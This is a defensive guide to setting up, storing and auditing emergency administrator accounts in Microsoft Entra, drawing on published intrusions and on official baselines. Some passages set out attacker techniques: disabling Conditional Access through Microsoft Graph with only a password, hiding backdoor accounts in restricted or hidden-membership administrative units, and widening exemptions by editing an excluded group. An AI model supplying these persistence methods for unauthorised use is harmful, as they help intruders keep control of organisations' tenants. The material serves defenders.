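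ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* reports that the intrusion affected 503 accounts, and that Microsoft had used the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in 2021. Like a forgotten emergency credential, the key was very powerful and still worked long after anyone should have needed it. Microsoft could have prevented the attack by retiring the key on time or checking tokens correctly. Better protection of customers' accounts would not have prevented it, though customers could still notice unusual access to their mail.

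Microsoft reports that once Storm-0501 had Global Administrator rights in a victim's tenant, it made that tenant trust an outside tenant that the group controlled. The group could then forge sign-ins as almost any user and use that user's roles. Changing the emergency account's password does not close this back door, so responders also need to check which outside identity providers the tenant trusts.

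### How the cases compare with emergency accounts

| Case | What it shares with an emergency account | What is different | What would probably have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | An old account without MFA, and an old application with too much power | The password was guessable, and the account was apparently not an administrator's | MFA on the account, and removal of the application's access |
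| Password spraying, June 2026 | MFA policies did not apply to the sign-ins | The passwords had leaked, and at least some accounts belonged to ordinary users | MFA for all users and applications, and new passwords |
| Former employee's account | Administrator rights, no MFA and no current owner | The organisation had no reason to keep the account | Prompt removal, MFA, and no credentials stored on the server |
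| Storm-0501 | A Global Administrator account that belonged to no person and had no MFA method | The account came from the local directory | A cloud-only account with MFA already registered |
| Russian actors at the non-governmental organisation | A dormant account with no MFA device | The password was simple, and the account apparently had no administrator rights at first | Disabling the account, and MFA that refuses sign-ins when its server is unreachable |
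| Stryker, as reported | Global Administrator power | The intruders created the account during the attack | Phishing-resistant MFA, a second approval for wipes, and an alarm on new administrators |
| Storm-0558 | An old and powerful credential that still worked | The credential was Microsoft's signing key, so no customer account was involved | Retiring the key, and correct checking of tokens |

Missing MFA appears in more of these cases than any other weakness. There is much less evidence that intruders have benefited from exemptions from Conditional Access, the feature that most clearly sets emergency accounts apart. In the June 2026 spraying, policies failed to apply mostly because administrators had drawn them too narrowly, and none of the cases involves an account that an organisation had deliberately exempted for emergencies.

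This is mildly reassuring for an organisation that keeps the exemptions and adds a hardware key. A random password and a registered key would have stopped intruders who guessed passwords or used leaked ones, and Storm-0501's password reset would not have worked on a cloud-only account. The emergency account is still vulnerable to someone who steals both the password and the key, and to an intruder who already has enough privileges in the tenant to change its credentials.

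### Why no public case names an emergency account

The simplest explanation is that intruders rarely need these accounts. A company may have two emergency accounts and hundreds of others, and the intruders in these cases found easier ways in. Some organisations also protect their emergency accounts well.

Public reports may also leave out the detail that would identify an emergency account. Microsoft calls the account in the Storm-0501 case a "non-human synced identity" and does not explain what the victim used it for. It could have been a service account, or even a badly configured emergency account. Government advisories often withhold the victim's name, so outsiders cannot ask what an account was for.

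Victims have reasons to say little. A company that had exempted its most powerful account from its own checks, and then lost control of it, would find that awkward to explain in court. Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US financial regulator, lists litigation, reputational damage and regulatory scrutiny among the possible consequences of the attack. Companies routinely include such lists, so this one does not explain why Stryker has said so little about its administrator accounts.

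Some victims may not know that an intruder has used their administrator accounts. An intruder who takes the right password from a vault can sign in without a string of failed attempts, and the organisation may never have logged the sign-in or may have deleted the log by the time anyone looks.

The lack of a public case is some evidence, though weak, that state intruders rarely get in through emergency accounts. Microsoft published embarrassing details about its own test account, and US agencies have described several intrusions in enough detail to identify the settings that failed. If state intruders often used emergency accounts, it would probably have appeared in at least one report. This is less reassuring for an organisation that a capable state has singled out, because even a rare method could be used against it. Its security team can accurately tell management that state intruders have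 exploited dormant accounts without MFA, but not that they are known to hunt for emergency accounts.

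## Creating the accounts, limiting their exemptions and guarding them from other administrators

An organisation should create its emergency accounts before it enforces its first restrictive Conditional Access policy, because a faulty policy could leave nobody able to sign in and create them. The steps below mostly follow Microsoft's main guidance page.

1. Create at least two accounts that exist only in Entra, with addresses ending in onmicrosoft.com. They don't depend on the company's own directory, which may fail or, as in the Storm-0501 case, fall to an intruder. The second account is there in case someone deletes, disables or misconfigures the first.
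2. Make the Global Administrator role permanently active on both. An account that must first activate the role depends on PIM and perhaps on an approver.
3. Register a passkey or certificate on each account, of a different kind from the one that everyday administrators use. Do this before exempting the account from any policy, because an exempt account with nothing registered has only its password to protect it.
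4. Exclude the accounts from every enforced policy that blocks or restricts sign-in. Report-only policies can wait, since they block nobody.
5. Make sure that the credentials don't expire and that no clean-up script removes the accounts for being inactive.
6. Restrict who can change the accounts and the group that exempts them.
7. Sign in with every registered key before locking any of them away.

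A company that also runs an on-premises directory needs separate emergency access to it. Microsoft advises that neither kind of emergency access should depend on the other.

### Choosing a passkey or certificate

Microsoft recommends a passkey and suggests certificates only for organisations that already have the infrastructure to issue them. The security company NVISO prefers hardware security keys, a form of passkey. NVISO's *Emergency Accounts* (2024) points out that a passkey on a phone or laptop needs a device that somebody keeps charged and updated, even if it fits in a safe. Certificates depend on the systems that validate them. They also expire, which is awkward for a credential that is supposed to last indefinitely.

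The emergency sign-in method should differ from the everyday one so that a single fault can't disable both. In Microsoft's example, a company's administrators normally use the Authenticator app, while its emergency accounts use security keys. That difference is getting harder to maintain. Fernando and Fernando (2026) report in *Entra 🆔 News #165 → This week in Microsoft Entra* that Microsoft began making passkeys the default in Entra on 1 September 2026 and will retire its own text-message and voice MFA on 1 February 2027.

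If everyday administrators also carry hardware keys, the company can at least buy the emergency keys from another manufacturer. NVISO recommends registering more than one key on each account, preferably from different makers, and cites a recently found vulnerability in YubiKeys, a popular brand. However, all the keys still depend on passkeys being enabled in the organisation's tenant, so an administrator who turned passkeys off could disable every key at once. A company that already issues certificates could avoid this by having the second emergency account sign in with a certificate.

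### What mandatory MFA changed

Many organisations used to exempt an emergency account from MFA and protect it with only a long password, printed and kept in one safe or split between two. Replying to a reader of its article *Mandatory MFA Requirement for Access to Azure Sites and Tools* (2024), Office 365 for IT Pros confirmed that Microsoft's new requirement overturned that practice.

Microsoft introduced the requirement in two phases. The first began in October 2024 with the Azure portal and the Entra and Intune admin centres, and extended to the Microsoft 365 admin centre from February 2025. The second began on 1 October 2025 and covers the command-line and programming tools that manage Azure resources. Customers with complex systems could postpone the first phase until 30 September 2025 and the second until 1 July 2026.

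The requirement works outside the customer's Conditional Access policies, so excluding an account from those policies doesn't exempt it from the requirement. In the first phase, the portals themselves require MFA. In the second, according to Microsoft's announcement, the check takes place in Azure Resource Manager, which carries out changes to Azure resources. Microsoft's documentation says that the requirement applies to all user accounts, including break-glass accounts, and that customers can't opt out. Microsoft's support staff can temporarily lift the second phase, but only if a Global Administrator asks them to, which may be difficult during a lockout.

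The rule still leaves a good deal open to someone who has only a password:

| Service | Mandatory MFA | What a password alone may still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Azure portal, and Entra, Intune and Microsoft 365 admin centres | Required | Nothing, unless the user can register an MFA method on the spot |
| Azure command-line and programming tools | Required to create, change or delete resources | Signing in and reading |
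| Microsoft Graph | Generally not required | Reading and changing the directory, if no Conditional Access policy prevents it |
| Other applications | Not required by this rule | Whatever the application and the customer's policies permit |
| Azure for US Government and other sovereign clouds | Not enforced | Whatever the customer's policies permit |

The second row may explain why the password sprayers of June 2026 could sign in through Azure's command-line tool eight months after the second phase began. Microsoft lets users sign in to that tool without MFA and stops them only when they try to change something. Some victims may also have postponed the second phase until July.

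Microsoft Graph is the most serious gap for an emergency account. Fernando (2026), in *Conditional Access Gaps and the App Back Door, with Brandon Colley*, warns that a single-factor sign-in can sometimes reach it. Colley, a consultant who has reviewed well over a thousand Conditional Access policies, advises customers not to rely on Microsoft's mandatory MFA. Compass Security demonstrated the problem in a tenant whose MFA policy covered only the web-based admin portals. Its testers reached Microsoft Graph with only a Global Administrator's password and switched off a Conditional Access policy.

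A password-only account is therefore a poor choice for both availability and security. Legitimate administrators may be unable to sign in to the portals, while an intruder who knows Microsoft Graph may be able to take over the tenant.

### Microsoft's conflicting advice

Microsoft still publishes the old advice alongside the new. On its main page, it recommends a passkey or certificate for each emergency account and says that either method satisfies the mandatory MFA requirement. But on a page in its Zero Trust workshop, a set of planning guides for customers, it recommends strong random passwords and says that at least one account should be exempt from all Conditional Access policies and all MFA requirements. The same page describes a security key for the second account as optional.

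A customer can't follow the workshop page fully in the public cloud, because nobody can exempt an account from the mandatory requirement. A team that tries will get an account that can't open the Entra admin centre, which is probably the first place anyone would go to correct a faulty policy, so the main page is the one to follow. An assessor who finds a password-only account should ask when the organisation last used it to open that admin centre, since it may have worked at setup and stopped working later.

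### Exempting one account or both

The workshop page's "at least one" seems to be left over from older Microsoft advice. NVISO described it in 2024 as Microsoft's normal recommendation, and a widely used benchmark from the Center for Internet Security (CIS) still includes it. Microsoft now tells customers on its main page to exclude their emergency accounts, without suggesting that one should stay subject to the policies.

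Leaving the second account under the ordinary policies makes its key less useful to an intruder, who would also need, for example, a managed device. Only one credential in the company would then open the tenant from any computer. The second account would still work in many emergencies, such as a failure of the company's identity provider or the loss of everyone's phones.

If only one emergency account is exempt from the access policies, the other won't work when those policies cause the lockout. For example, if a faulty device rule shuts everyone out and the exempt account's key is broken, the rule will block the second account too. The second account is meant to work when the first doesn't, so most organisations should exempt both and require strong sign-in on each. An organisation that fears theft much more than a long lockout could reasonably exempt only one.

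### A dedicated policy for the emergency accounts

Emergency accounts that are exempt from the ordinary policies can still have their own. NVISO recommends writing specific policies for these accounts to compensate for the exclusions. The simplest such policy would cover both accounts and all resources, and would require only phishing-resistant sign-in.

On its main page, Microsoft argues against this because the registered passkey or certificate already protects the account, and any enforced policy might block it in an emergency. Microsoft takes the same approach in an AI agent that reviews customers' sign-in protections, released as a preview in November. According to Microsoft (2026), the agent recommends a policy requiring phishing-resistant MFA for privileged users but exempts the emergency accounts.

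Registering a passkey doesn't force anyone to use it, which weakens Microsoft's argument. If the account also has a password, someone who obtains it may be able to reach Microsoft Graph without the passkey. A dedicated policy requiring the passkey prevents this and adds little risk of lockout, since Entra checks both without relying on a phone network or an outside identity provider. NVISO recommends making the account passwordless, which also helps, but an administrator with enough privileges could set a new password.

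The dedicated policy seems worth having on balance, although it is one more thing that somebody can misconfigure. A cautious team could apply it to one account first, and to the other only after the first has passed a drill.

NVISO would go further and allow sign-ins only from the places where the company keeps its keys. This would stop a thief from using a stolen key elsewhere, but it would also lock out the company if the office network failed or its internet address changed, so it is safer to set an alarm for sign-ins from unexpected places than to block them.

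### Shared or individual accounts

Microsoft's default is a small number of shared accounts that aren't assigned to any individual, with credentials that several administrators can reach. A shared account still works after any one person leaves, and the company can require two people to be present when someone uses it. Sharing accounts also keeps the number of permanent Global Administrators low.

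Microsoft's alternative is a separate emergency account for each administrator. The logs then show whose account was used, and administrators can use their accounts from wherever they are, which matters if the safe is in a building that nobody can enter. But a company with six administrators would have six permanent, exempt Global Administrator accounts, and six people who could each use one alone. For a company worried about a state intruder, that is a lot of added risk in exchange for better logs, because a record of who opened the safe can also identify the user of a shared account.

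NVISO suggests that a company could manage with one shared account and several keys kept in different places. This makes monitoring easier, but the extra keys don't help if someone deletes the account or a policy blocks it, so Microsoft's minimum of two accounts is better.

### Standing privilege or activation on request

Giving an unused account permanent power goes against most other advice about administrators. Microsoft recommends requiring approval to activate the Global Administrator role, because otherwise an intruder who has stolen an eligible administrator's credentials can activate it within seconds. On the same page, Microsoft recommends having two emergency accounts that hold the role permanently.

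The two recommendations are compatible, because activation protects an emergency account only if someone else has to approve it. That requirement would make the account useless when no approver can sign in, which is one of the situations it exists for. Activation without approval only delays an intruder by seconds and adds a log entry, and it makes the account depend on PIM. Standing privilege is therefore the better choice here, and an alarm on every sign-in can replace the missing log entry.

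The permanent role doesn't have to include permanent access to everything. Microsoft advises that Global Administrators have no standing access to Azure subscriptions, which contain a company's cloud servers and storage, and grant it to themselves only when they need it. The same should apply to emergency accounts. An intruder who used one to reach the servers would first have to grant themselves access, which defenders can detect.

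### The secure workstation that nothing enforces

Microsoft says that people must use emergency accounts from a designated secure workstation, a computer reserved for administrative work. This is meant to keep malware on an ordinary laptop from stealing the session. For everyday administrators, a Conditional Access policy can enforce this by blocking other devices.

An emergency account that is exempt from device policies can sign in from any computer, so the requirement to use the designated workstation is only a written procedure, which a thief will ignore. Adding a device rule just for these accounts could again let a device management fault lock them out. It is more practical to keep the workstation ready, check the sign-in log to confirm that people used it, and treat sign-ins from any other computer as suspicious.

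### Who can change the accounts and the excluded group

Someone who can reset an emergency account's credentials can use the account without opening the safe. Because the account is a Global Administrator, ordinary helpdesk staff can't reset its password, but other Global Administrators and holders of the less well-known Privileged Authentication Administrator role can.

The group excluded from Conditional Access is often less well protected. *1.1.2 (L1) Ensure two emergency access accounts have been defined*, a CIS benchmark recommendation reproduced by the security company Tenable, warns that if this is an ordinary security group, anyone with the Groups Administrator role can bypass Conditional Access entirely by adding an account to it. An owner of the group could do the same, as could an application with permission to edit groups.

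Entra has two features that restrict such changes. One is the role-assignable group, which Microsoft designed to hold administrator roles. By default, only Privileged Role Administrators and Global Administrators can change its members, although they can delegate this to group owners. Microsoft also prevents less privileged administrators from resetting the credentials of the group's members and owners. An organisation can make a group role-assignable only when creating it, so it may need to replace an existing excluded group.

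The other is the restricted management administrative unit. Only administrators assigned to the unit can change the accounts in it, so even a Global Administrator without that assignment can't edit an account, reset its password or delete it. But according to Microsoft, Global Administrators and Privileged Role Administrators can still manage the unit itself. They can remove the account from the unit or give themselves a role over it, and Entra records either step in the audit log.

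| Object | Who can change it with no extra protection | Who can change it inside a restricted unit |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency account's password | Global Administrators and Privileged Authentication Administrators | Nobody, until someone takes the account out of the unit |
| Members of an ordinary excluded group | Groups Administrators, the group's owners and some applications | Administrators and applications with a suitable role over the unit |
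| Members of a role-assignable excluded group | Global Administrators, Privileged Role Administrators and the group's owners | Nobody, until someone takes the group out of the unit |
| Conditional Access policy | Administrators with rights over Conditional Access | No change, because a unit can't contain policies |

Nobody can reset an emergency account's password while the account is in the unit, because no Entra role that an organisation can assign over a single unit allows resetting a Global Administrator's password. According to Microsoft's page on assigning such roles, they don't allow password resets or changes to sign-in methods for other administrators. The restriction completely stops a Privileged Authentication Administrator, who can't manage units. A Global Administrator can still remove the account from the unit and then reset the password, but defenders can detect the removal.

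The unit doesn't stop other administrators from adding a protected account to more groups, and one of those groups might bring the account under a blocking policy that doesn't exclude it. Microsoft's list of blocked operations also doesn't mention removing a role, so the security team should test whether someone could remove the Global Administrator role from an account in the unit.

The protection can also hinder defenders. If an intruder gets hold of an emergency account, responders can't disable it or end its sessions until they remove it from the unit. Datadog Security Labs' *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) found that these actions stayed blocked for about five minutes after the removal. Deleting the whole unit may be slower, since Microsoft says the protection can then take up to 30 minutes to disappear. The incident plan should therefore have responders remove the account from the unit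 and leave the unit in place.

Entra's PIM, entitlement management and access reviews (in which someone periodically confirms that each member still belongs) can't manage users or groups inside a restricted unit. CIS suggests both access reviews and a restricted unit for emergency accounts, so a company that follows both suggestions will have to do the reviews by hand.

McNulty (2025), in *Restricted Management Admin Units (RMAU) in #EntraID*, recommends restricted units for groups used in Conditional Access policies, mainly to stop people from changing or deleting them by accident. He also likes to control exclusions with access packages, through which users request membership. Access packages are part of entitlement management, which according to Microsoft can't manage groups in a restricted unit, so each group can use only one of the two tools. The emergency group belongs in a restricted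 unit because its membership should hardly ever change. Access packages are better for temporary exemptions from a travel restriction, which people may need every week.

A sensible arrangement is to put the two accounts in a restricted unit and exclude them from policies through a role-assignable group with no owners. Putting the group in the unit as well would prevent changes to its membership. Alternatively, a company could exclude both accounts by name in every policy. Nobody could then extend the exemption by editing a group, but every new policy would need two correct entries.

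If the company appoints administrators for the unit, it should check which policies protect them. Compass Security notes that a policy aimed at holders of a role doesn't cover people who hold that role only over a unit. A rule requiring phishing-resistant MFA for all Groups Administrators therefore wouldn't apply to the one who manages the excluded group through the unit, unless another policy covers that person.

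None of these measures stops a malicious Global Administrator, who can undo them all. An organisation also needs a way to recover if someone deletes an account or group. In December 2026 Microsoft announced a preview feature that prevents anyone from permanently deleting critical Entra objects for seven days after the initial deletion, which leaves time to restore them if an administrator can still sign in.

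### How intruders can use the same protection

Intruders can use a restricted unit to protect their own accounts. Datadog described how someone who already has the Global Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator role could create a unit and put a backdoor account in it. A responder who finds the account then can't delete it, edit it or end its sessions, even as a Global Administrator. The responder has to work out why, remove the account from the unit and wait five minutes before disabling it.

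A second method conceals what the backdoor account can do. Entra also allows units with hidden membership, which administrators can create through Microsoft Graph but not through the portal. The intruder puts important users in such a unit and gives the backdoor account the power to reset their passwords and MFA methods. In Datadog's tests, nine roles could see the members, including Global Administrator and Global Reader. Security Administrator, Security Operator and Security Reader could not, so the people most likely to investigate would see a unit that looks empty.

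Datadog doesn't consider this a vulnerability, because the features work as Microsoft intended, and it doesn't report any intruder using them. Both methods require privileges that already give an intruder control of the tenant. They would mainly help an intruder who hopes to stay for months to keep access after a clean-up.

Responders at a company that protects its emergency accounts this way expect to find a unit containing powerful accounts that nobody can edit, so they might mistake an intruder's unit for the legitimate one. The incident plan should therefore list the permanent identifier of every approved unit and every emergency account. Datadog recommends monitoring the creation of units, changes to their membership and the assignment of roles over them, even in tenants that don't use units. At least one investigator should have the Global Reader role, which reveals hidden members without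 allowing changes.

### An exclusion audit of 20 policies

Exclusions accumulate because adding someone to an existing group is the quickest way to fix a sign-in problem, and nobody complains about being exempt. Suppose a company has 20 Conditional Access policies and two emergency accounts, A and B. Years ago it created an ordinary security group called "CA exceptions". An auditor lists every policy and who is exempt from it:

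| Number of policies | State | Who is exempt | Effect on the emergency accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Enforced | The "CA exceptions" group | Both can sign in |
| 2 | Enforced | Account A, by name | A can sign in, but B must meet a device rule and a country rule |
| 1 | Enforced | Nobody | Both could be blocked if Entra rates the sign-in as high-risk |
| 1 | Enforced | Nobody, as it applies only to A and B | Both must use a passkey, as intended |
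| 2 | Report-only | Nobody | None until someone enforces them |
| 1 | Switched off | Nobody | None until someone enforces it |

The first question in the audit is whether the emergency accounts would work. Account B might not, because an administrator wrote two of the policies before the account existed, so they may not exempt it. The policy on high-risk sign-ins could block both accounts, since an automated system may well class a sign-in from an unfamiliar computer after months of disuse as high-risk.

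The auditor then checks who else is in the exempted group. It has seven members: the two emergency accounts, a contractor whose project has ended, a director who once needed email abroad, two administrators whom a colleague added during a lockout, and an account for a meeting-room screen that can't answer an MFA prompt. The last five each needed an exemption from one policy at the time but were exempted from 13. That makes 65 exemptions, 60 of which nobody intended. Only the screen's exemption from the MFA policy is still justified.

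The two administrators are the most urgent problem, because a stolen password for either might now be enough to reach Microsoft Graph. Exemptions for locations matter too. Compass Security regularly finds that companies exempt their office's IP addresses from MFA, and that the exempt range sometimes includes the guest Wi-Fi.

Removing the five stray members would help at once, but a Groups Administrator could put them back tomorrow. A more lasting repair would go like this:

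1. Create a role-assignable group that contains only A and B.
2. Exclude it from all the policies except the dedicated one. This means 19 changes, including the policies that aren't enforced yet.
3. Simulate a sign-in for each account with Entra's What If tool, which shows the policies that would apply. Only the dedicated policy should appear.
4. Sign in for real with both accounts.
5. Give the meeting-room screen its own exclusion from the MFA policy, with a named owner and a review date.
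6. Remove the old group from the 13 policies and watch for sign-ins that fail.

The company should add the new group before removing the old one, so that the emergency accounts are always exempt. Fernando suggests checking what each policy doesn't do and whether another policy covers the gap. Checking the old group this way would have shown that 13 policies did nothing to protect five ordinary accounts.

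A new Entra feature may make such audits shorter. In October, Microsoft (2026) introduced policy plans, which group several rules under one shared set of users and exclusions. Microsoft's demonstration excludes a break-glass group once for the whole plan. An administrator who adds a rule to a plan can no longer forget the exclusion, but a mistake in the shared settings affects every rule in the plan. Older policies remain alongside the plans, so an auditor has to check both until the company switches off the old ones.

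### What the official baselines require

CIS, the US agency CISA and the Australian agency ASD all publish settings for Microsoft's cloud, and all of them allow for emergency accounts. Their requirements differ most on exemptions:

| Setting | CIS Microsoft 365 benchmark, version 6 | CISA baseline | ASD blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency accounts | Two | No number given | Two |
| Global Administrators | Two to four | Two to eight | Both emergency accounts hold the role |
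| Exempt from Conditional Access | At least one emergency account | The instructions name no exemption | Both emergency accounts |
| Sign-in method | Random password of at least 16 characters, with a passkey or certificate recommended for MFA | Phishing-resistant MFA for all users | Not specified in the account settings |

Tenable's *CIS Microsoft 365 Foundations v6.0.0 L1 E3* lists a maximum of four Global Administrators. If the two emergency accounts count towards that limit, only two people can hold the role for everyday work. CISA says it allows up to eight partly to make room for emergency access. An organisation that gave every administrator an individual emergency account could easily exceed either limit.

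CISA's baseline is mandatory for US federal civilian agencies. It prohibits permanently active assignments of the most powerful roles, except for emergency accounts and some service accounts. It also requires approval to activate the Global Administrator role.

CISA's instructions for Conditional Access are riskier if an administrator follows them literally. They apply each general rule to "All users" and don't tell the administrator to exclude anyone. One rule, recommended but not mandatory, requires a managed device. Another blocks users whom Entra rates as high-risk until an administrator clears them, and in a lockout there may be no administrator able to do that. The baseline says some of the linked Microsoft instructions assume the agency already has emergency accounts. It also recommends starting every policy in report-only mode and monitoring for unintended exclusions. An agency should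 add the intended exclusions itself and record the reason for each.

ASD's *Break glass account setup* is the simplest of the three. It creates two Global Administrator accounts and puts both in the groups that Conditional Access policies exclude. It names them "Break Glass 1" and "Break Glass 2", which makes them easy for both responders and intruders to recognise. ASD says its settings are a starting point and don't prescribe how an organisation must build its system.

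Tenable says its scanner doesn't check the CIS requirement for emergency accounts and that someone has to review the settings by hand, so passing an automated scan is no evidence that the requirement is met. The assessor should also ask which version of the benchmark the organisation used. According to the software company OneAdvanced, version 7.0.0 adds 21 controls, 12 of which CIS moved from its Azure benchmark, including some for Conditional Access.

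## Storing the credentials so that no one person can use them

Microsoft tells customers to keep emergency credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, where several administrators can reach them. This way, a fire or a colleague's absence is less likely to lock the company out. But any administrator who can open a safe and sign in alone can become Global Administrator without anyone else's agreement.

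The table compares four ways of storing a credential. Signing in to Entra with a hardware security key requires the key's PIN, so a company can give the key to one person and the PIN to another.

| Storage | Who can use it alone | What makes it unreachable | How theft would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online password vault | Anyone who can open the entry, and often the vault's administrators | An outage of the vault, or of the sign-in service it relies on | An entry in the vault's log, if somebody reads it |
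| Password in a sealed envelope | Anyone who can get to the envelope | A closed or burnt-out building | A torn or replaced envelope |
| Hardware key in a safe, with its PIN | Anyone who can open the safe | A closed building or a jammed lock | A missing key or a changed seal |
| Hardware key and PIN with different people | Nobody, unless one person obtains both | A closed building, a jammed lock, or the absence of either person | A missing key or a changed seal, but a copied PIN leaves no trace |

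The portals now require MFA, so an envelope with only a password in it is no longer much use to the company, but an envelope is still a good place for a PIN. Security keys lock after at most eight wrong PINs in a row, which stops a thief from guessing the PIN but also means that a custodian who misremembers it can lock the key.

### What intruders have taken from password vaults

Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking help desks, has targeted password vaults in at least three published cases. The security company ReliaQuest investigated one at a customer in 2023. The intruders got an IT administrator's credentials through a fraudulent reset and sent four MFA prompts within two minutes, the last of which succeeded. They then read SharePoint documents, including some on the company's password management.

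Once inside the network, the intruders downloaded a spreadsheet called "lastpass_export cleaned". LastPass is an online vault, so somebody had apparently copied its contents into an ordinary file. The intruders also tried to sign in to LastPass itself, and ReliaQuest was "moderately confident" that they eventually succeeded. The evidence is clearer that they got into a different vault, CyberArk. They used an infrastructure architect's account to take shared credentials for the servers that manage the company's virtual machines. They later deleted some of these credentials from the vault, apparently to make it harder for the company to access the servers.

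ReliaQuest doesn't mention an emergency account, but the case shows two weaknesses that matter for emergency access. A vault's log can't record who reads an exported copy, and an intruder who gets into a vault can steal the credentials and also leave the defenders without them.

ReliaQuest's *Scattered Spider x RansomHub* describes how the group opened a manufacturer's password vault in October 2024 after a few phone calls. The help desk reset the chief financial officer's account, but that account didn't have permission to open the vault. The intruders searched SharePoint for someone with more access, called again and got a domain administrator's account. They used it to open the vault through the company's single sign-on, and the vault's log recorded them reading a server password. They began encrypting the company's systems about six hours after the attack started.

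*Anatomy of a Scattered Spider attack* (Leyden, 2025) describes a third victim, which lost more than 1,400 secrets from its CyberArk vault. The intruders used compromised administrator accounts and probably a script. They and the defenders then fought over privileged roles until Microsoft had to step in and restore control of the tenant. Defenders in that position need an emergency account whose credentials are stored outside the compromised vault.

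Permission to manage a vault can be as dangerous as permission to read it. Microsoft reports that an intruder it calls Storm-2949 took over an account with the Owner role on one of the victim's cloud key vaults. In four minutes, the intruder changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets. An earlier attempt using a virtual machine's identity had failed because that identity lacked the necessary permissions.

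In these reports, the intruders took over the accounts of people who could already open the vault or change its settings. None of the reports describes anyone breaking a vault's encryption. A vault behind the company's single sign-on may also be unreachable during the outage that the emergency account is meant for. Practical 365 therefore recommends storing emergency passwords and MFA devices offline in a physical safe, not in the everyday vault. A vault that doesn't depend on Entra could reasonably hold a PIN for staff who work far from the safe, because the PIN is useless without the key.

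### Seals and their limits

Someone could take a hardware key from a safe, use it and put it back before the next inspection. A tamper-evident bag makes this harder to hide, because opening the bag should leave visible damage, and the printed serial number makes the bag harder to swap for a new one.

IANA, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, relies heavily on such bags to protect the internet's root key. This key signs the top level of the domain name system, the internet's address book, so that computers can detect forged entries. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires signed, sealed and numbered bags for any storage device that a trusted person isn't constantly watching. If IANA loses track of a new key's backup during courier transport, it must treat the key as compromised, even without evidence that anyone opened the bag.

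A company can use a simpler version of this procedure:

1. Two people put the key in a new bag and sign across the closure.
2. An inspector who can't open the safe and doesn't know the PIN writes down the bag's number. The inspector keeps this log away from the safe, since otherwise a thief could replace the bag and correct the log.
3. At irregular intervals, a custodian opens the safe and the inspector checks the number, the signatures and the edges of the bag.
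4. After every use, the custodians seal the key in a new bag. The inspector records the new number and the reason for opening the old one.

A skilled thief may be able to open and reseal some bags. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) says that when a recovery share passes to a new holder, staff should replace bags that have "known vulnerabilities".

Even a perfect seal shows only what has happened since somebody closed it. The person who set up the account may have copied the password or watched a colleague choose the PIN. Worse, they may have registered a second passkey and taken it home, which would let them open the account at any time without disturbing the sealed bag in the safe.

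The inspector needs only the Global Reader role to look for extra passkeys in Entra, which lists each account's registered sign-in methods. Microsoft recommends checking that nobody has registered an emergency account's MFA or password reset to their own device or personal details, at least every 90 days and whenever the IT staff changes.

Custodians need to sign in with every key from the safes as well as count the passkeys registered to the account. Otherwise, a dishonest administrator could register a key they keep for themselves under the name "Safe 2" and seal an unregistered key in the bag, and the count would still match. If Entra lists four passkeys for an account and four different keys from the safes work, then all of the account's passkeys were in the safes.

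A copied password or PIN won't appear in the list, because it isn't an extra sign-in method. The custodians should therefore change both whenever they reseal the key.

### Secret splitting and quorum approval

Giving the key to one person and the PIN to another prevents either from acting alone, but the company is locked out if either is unavailable. Secret splitting allows for absences by dividing a secret into n shares so that any k of them are enough to reconstruct it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for doing this in 1979.

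Suppose the secret is the number 42, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The company picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line y = 42 + 17x. The custodians receive the points (1, 59), (2, 76) and (3, 93). Any two points determine the line, which has y = 42 at x = 0. With a single point, the line could have any slope, so the secret could be anything. A threshold of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds use more complicated curves. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that fewer points than the threshold reveal nothing about the secret.

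Cutting a password into pieces is cruder. The group needs every piece, and each holder has fewer characters left to guess.

Whoever puts the shares of a split secret together sees the whole secret and can copy it, so the company has to change the secret after each use. A hardware key is built not to release the secret inside it, so the company can't split that secret, but it can split the key's PIN or the combination of the safe.

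With quorum approval, a device or service grants access only when at least k of n named people act together, and it never shows anyone the secret. This avoids the exposure that occurs when a split secret is reassembled. IANA uses both quorum approval and secret splitting. Seven volunteers from outside the organisation, called crypto officers, control the smartcards for each site, and three of the seven must take part before the tamper-resistant device that holds the root key will sign anything. If the devices fail, five of seven other volunteers can combine their shares of the key that protects the backups.

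The crypto officers' smartcards all have the PIN 11223344, which IANA prints in its public policy. Security therefore depends on controlling who can reach the cards. Each officer's card is in a safe deposit box that opens only with the officer's key and a second key held by IANA staff.

Entra has no setting that requires three people to sign in to an account together. A company that wants a quorum for its emergency accounts has to create one physically, with safes, boxes and PINs.

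### How many custodians to require

A higher threshold makes theft harder but also makes it more likely that too few custodians will be available. If each custodian is reachable with probability a, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least k of n is:

availability = sum over i from k to n of C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. The same formula gives the chance of theft when a is replaced with c, the probability that an intruder has compromised a given custodian.

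Take five custodians, a threshold of three and a = 0.9. The chance of reaching exactly three is about 7.3%, exactly four 32.8% and all five 59.0%, which adds up to 99.1%. With c = 0.05, the chance that an intruder has compromised at least three is 0.12%. The table gives the results for other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Chance that the company can get in | Chance that an intruder can |
|---|---|---|
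| Any 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| All 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| One person with the key, one with the PIN | 81.0% | 0.25% |
| Two people with access to the key, two others who know the PIN | 98.0% | 0.95% |

Requiring two of the five people instead of one is the best trade-off in the table, since it cuts the risk of theft by a factor of ten and barely reduces availability. Going from three to four lowers availability by more than seven percentage points to remove a risk that was already about one in a thousand. An ordinary company would probably stop at two or three, while a lab protecting model weights might accept four.

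The bottom two rows show why each role needs a deputy. If only one person held the key and only one held the PIN, the company would be locked out almost one time in five.

The percentages are rough because nobody knows a or c. If a state intruder has a 20% chance of compromising each custodian, the risk for three of five rises about fiftyfold, from 0.12% to 5.8%. If each custodian is reachable only 70% of the time over a holiday, availability falls to 84%.

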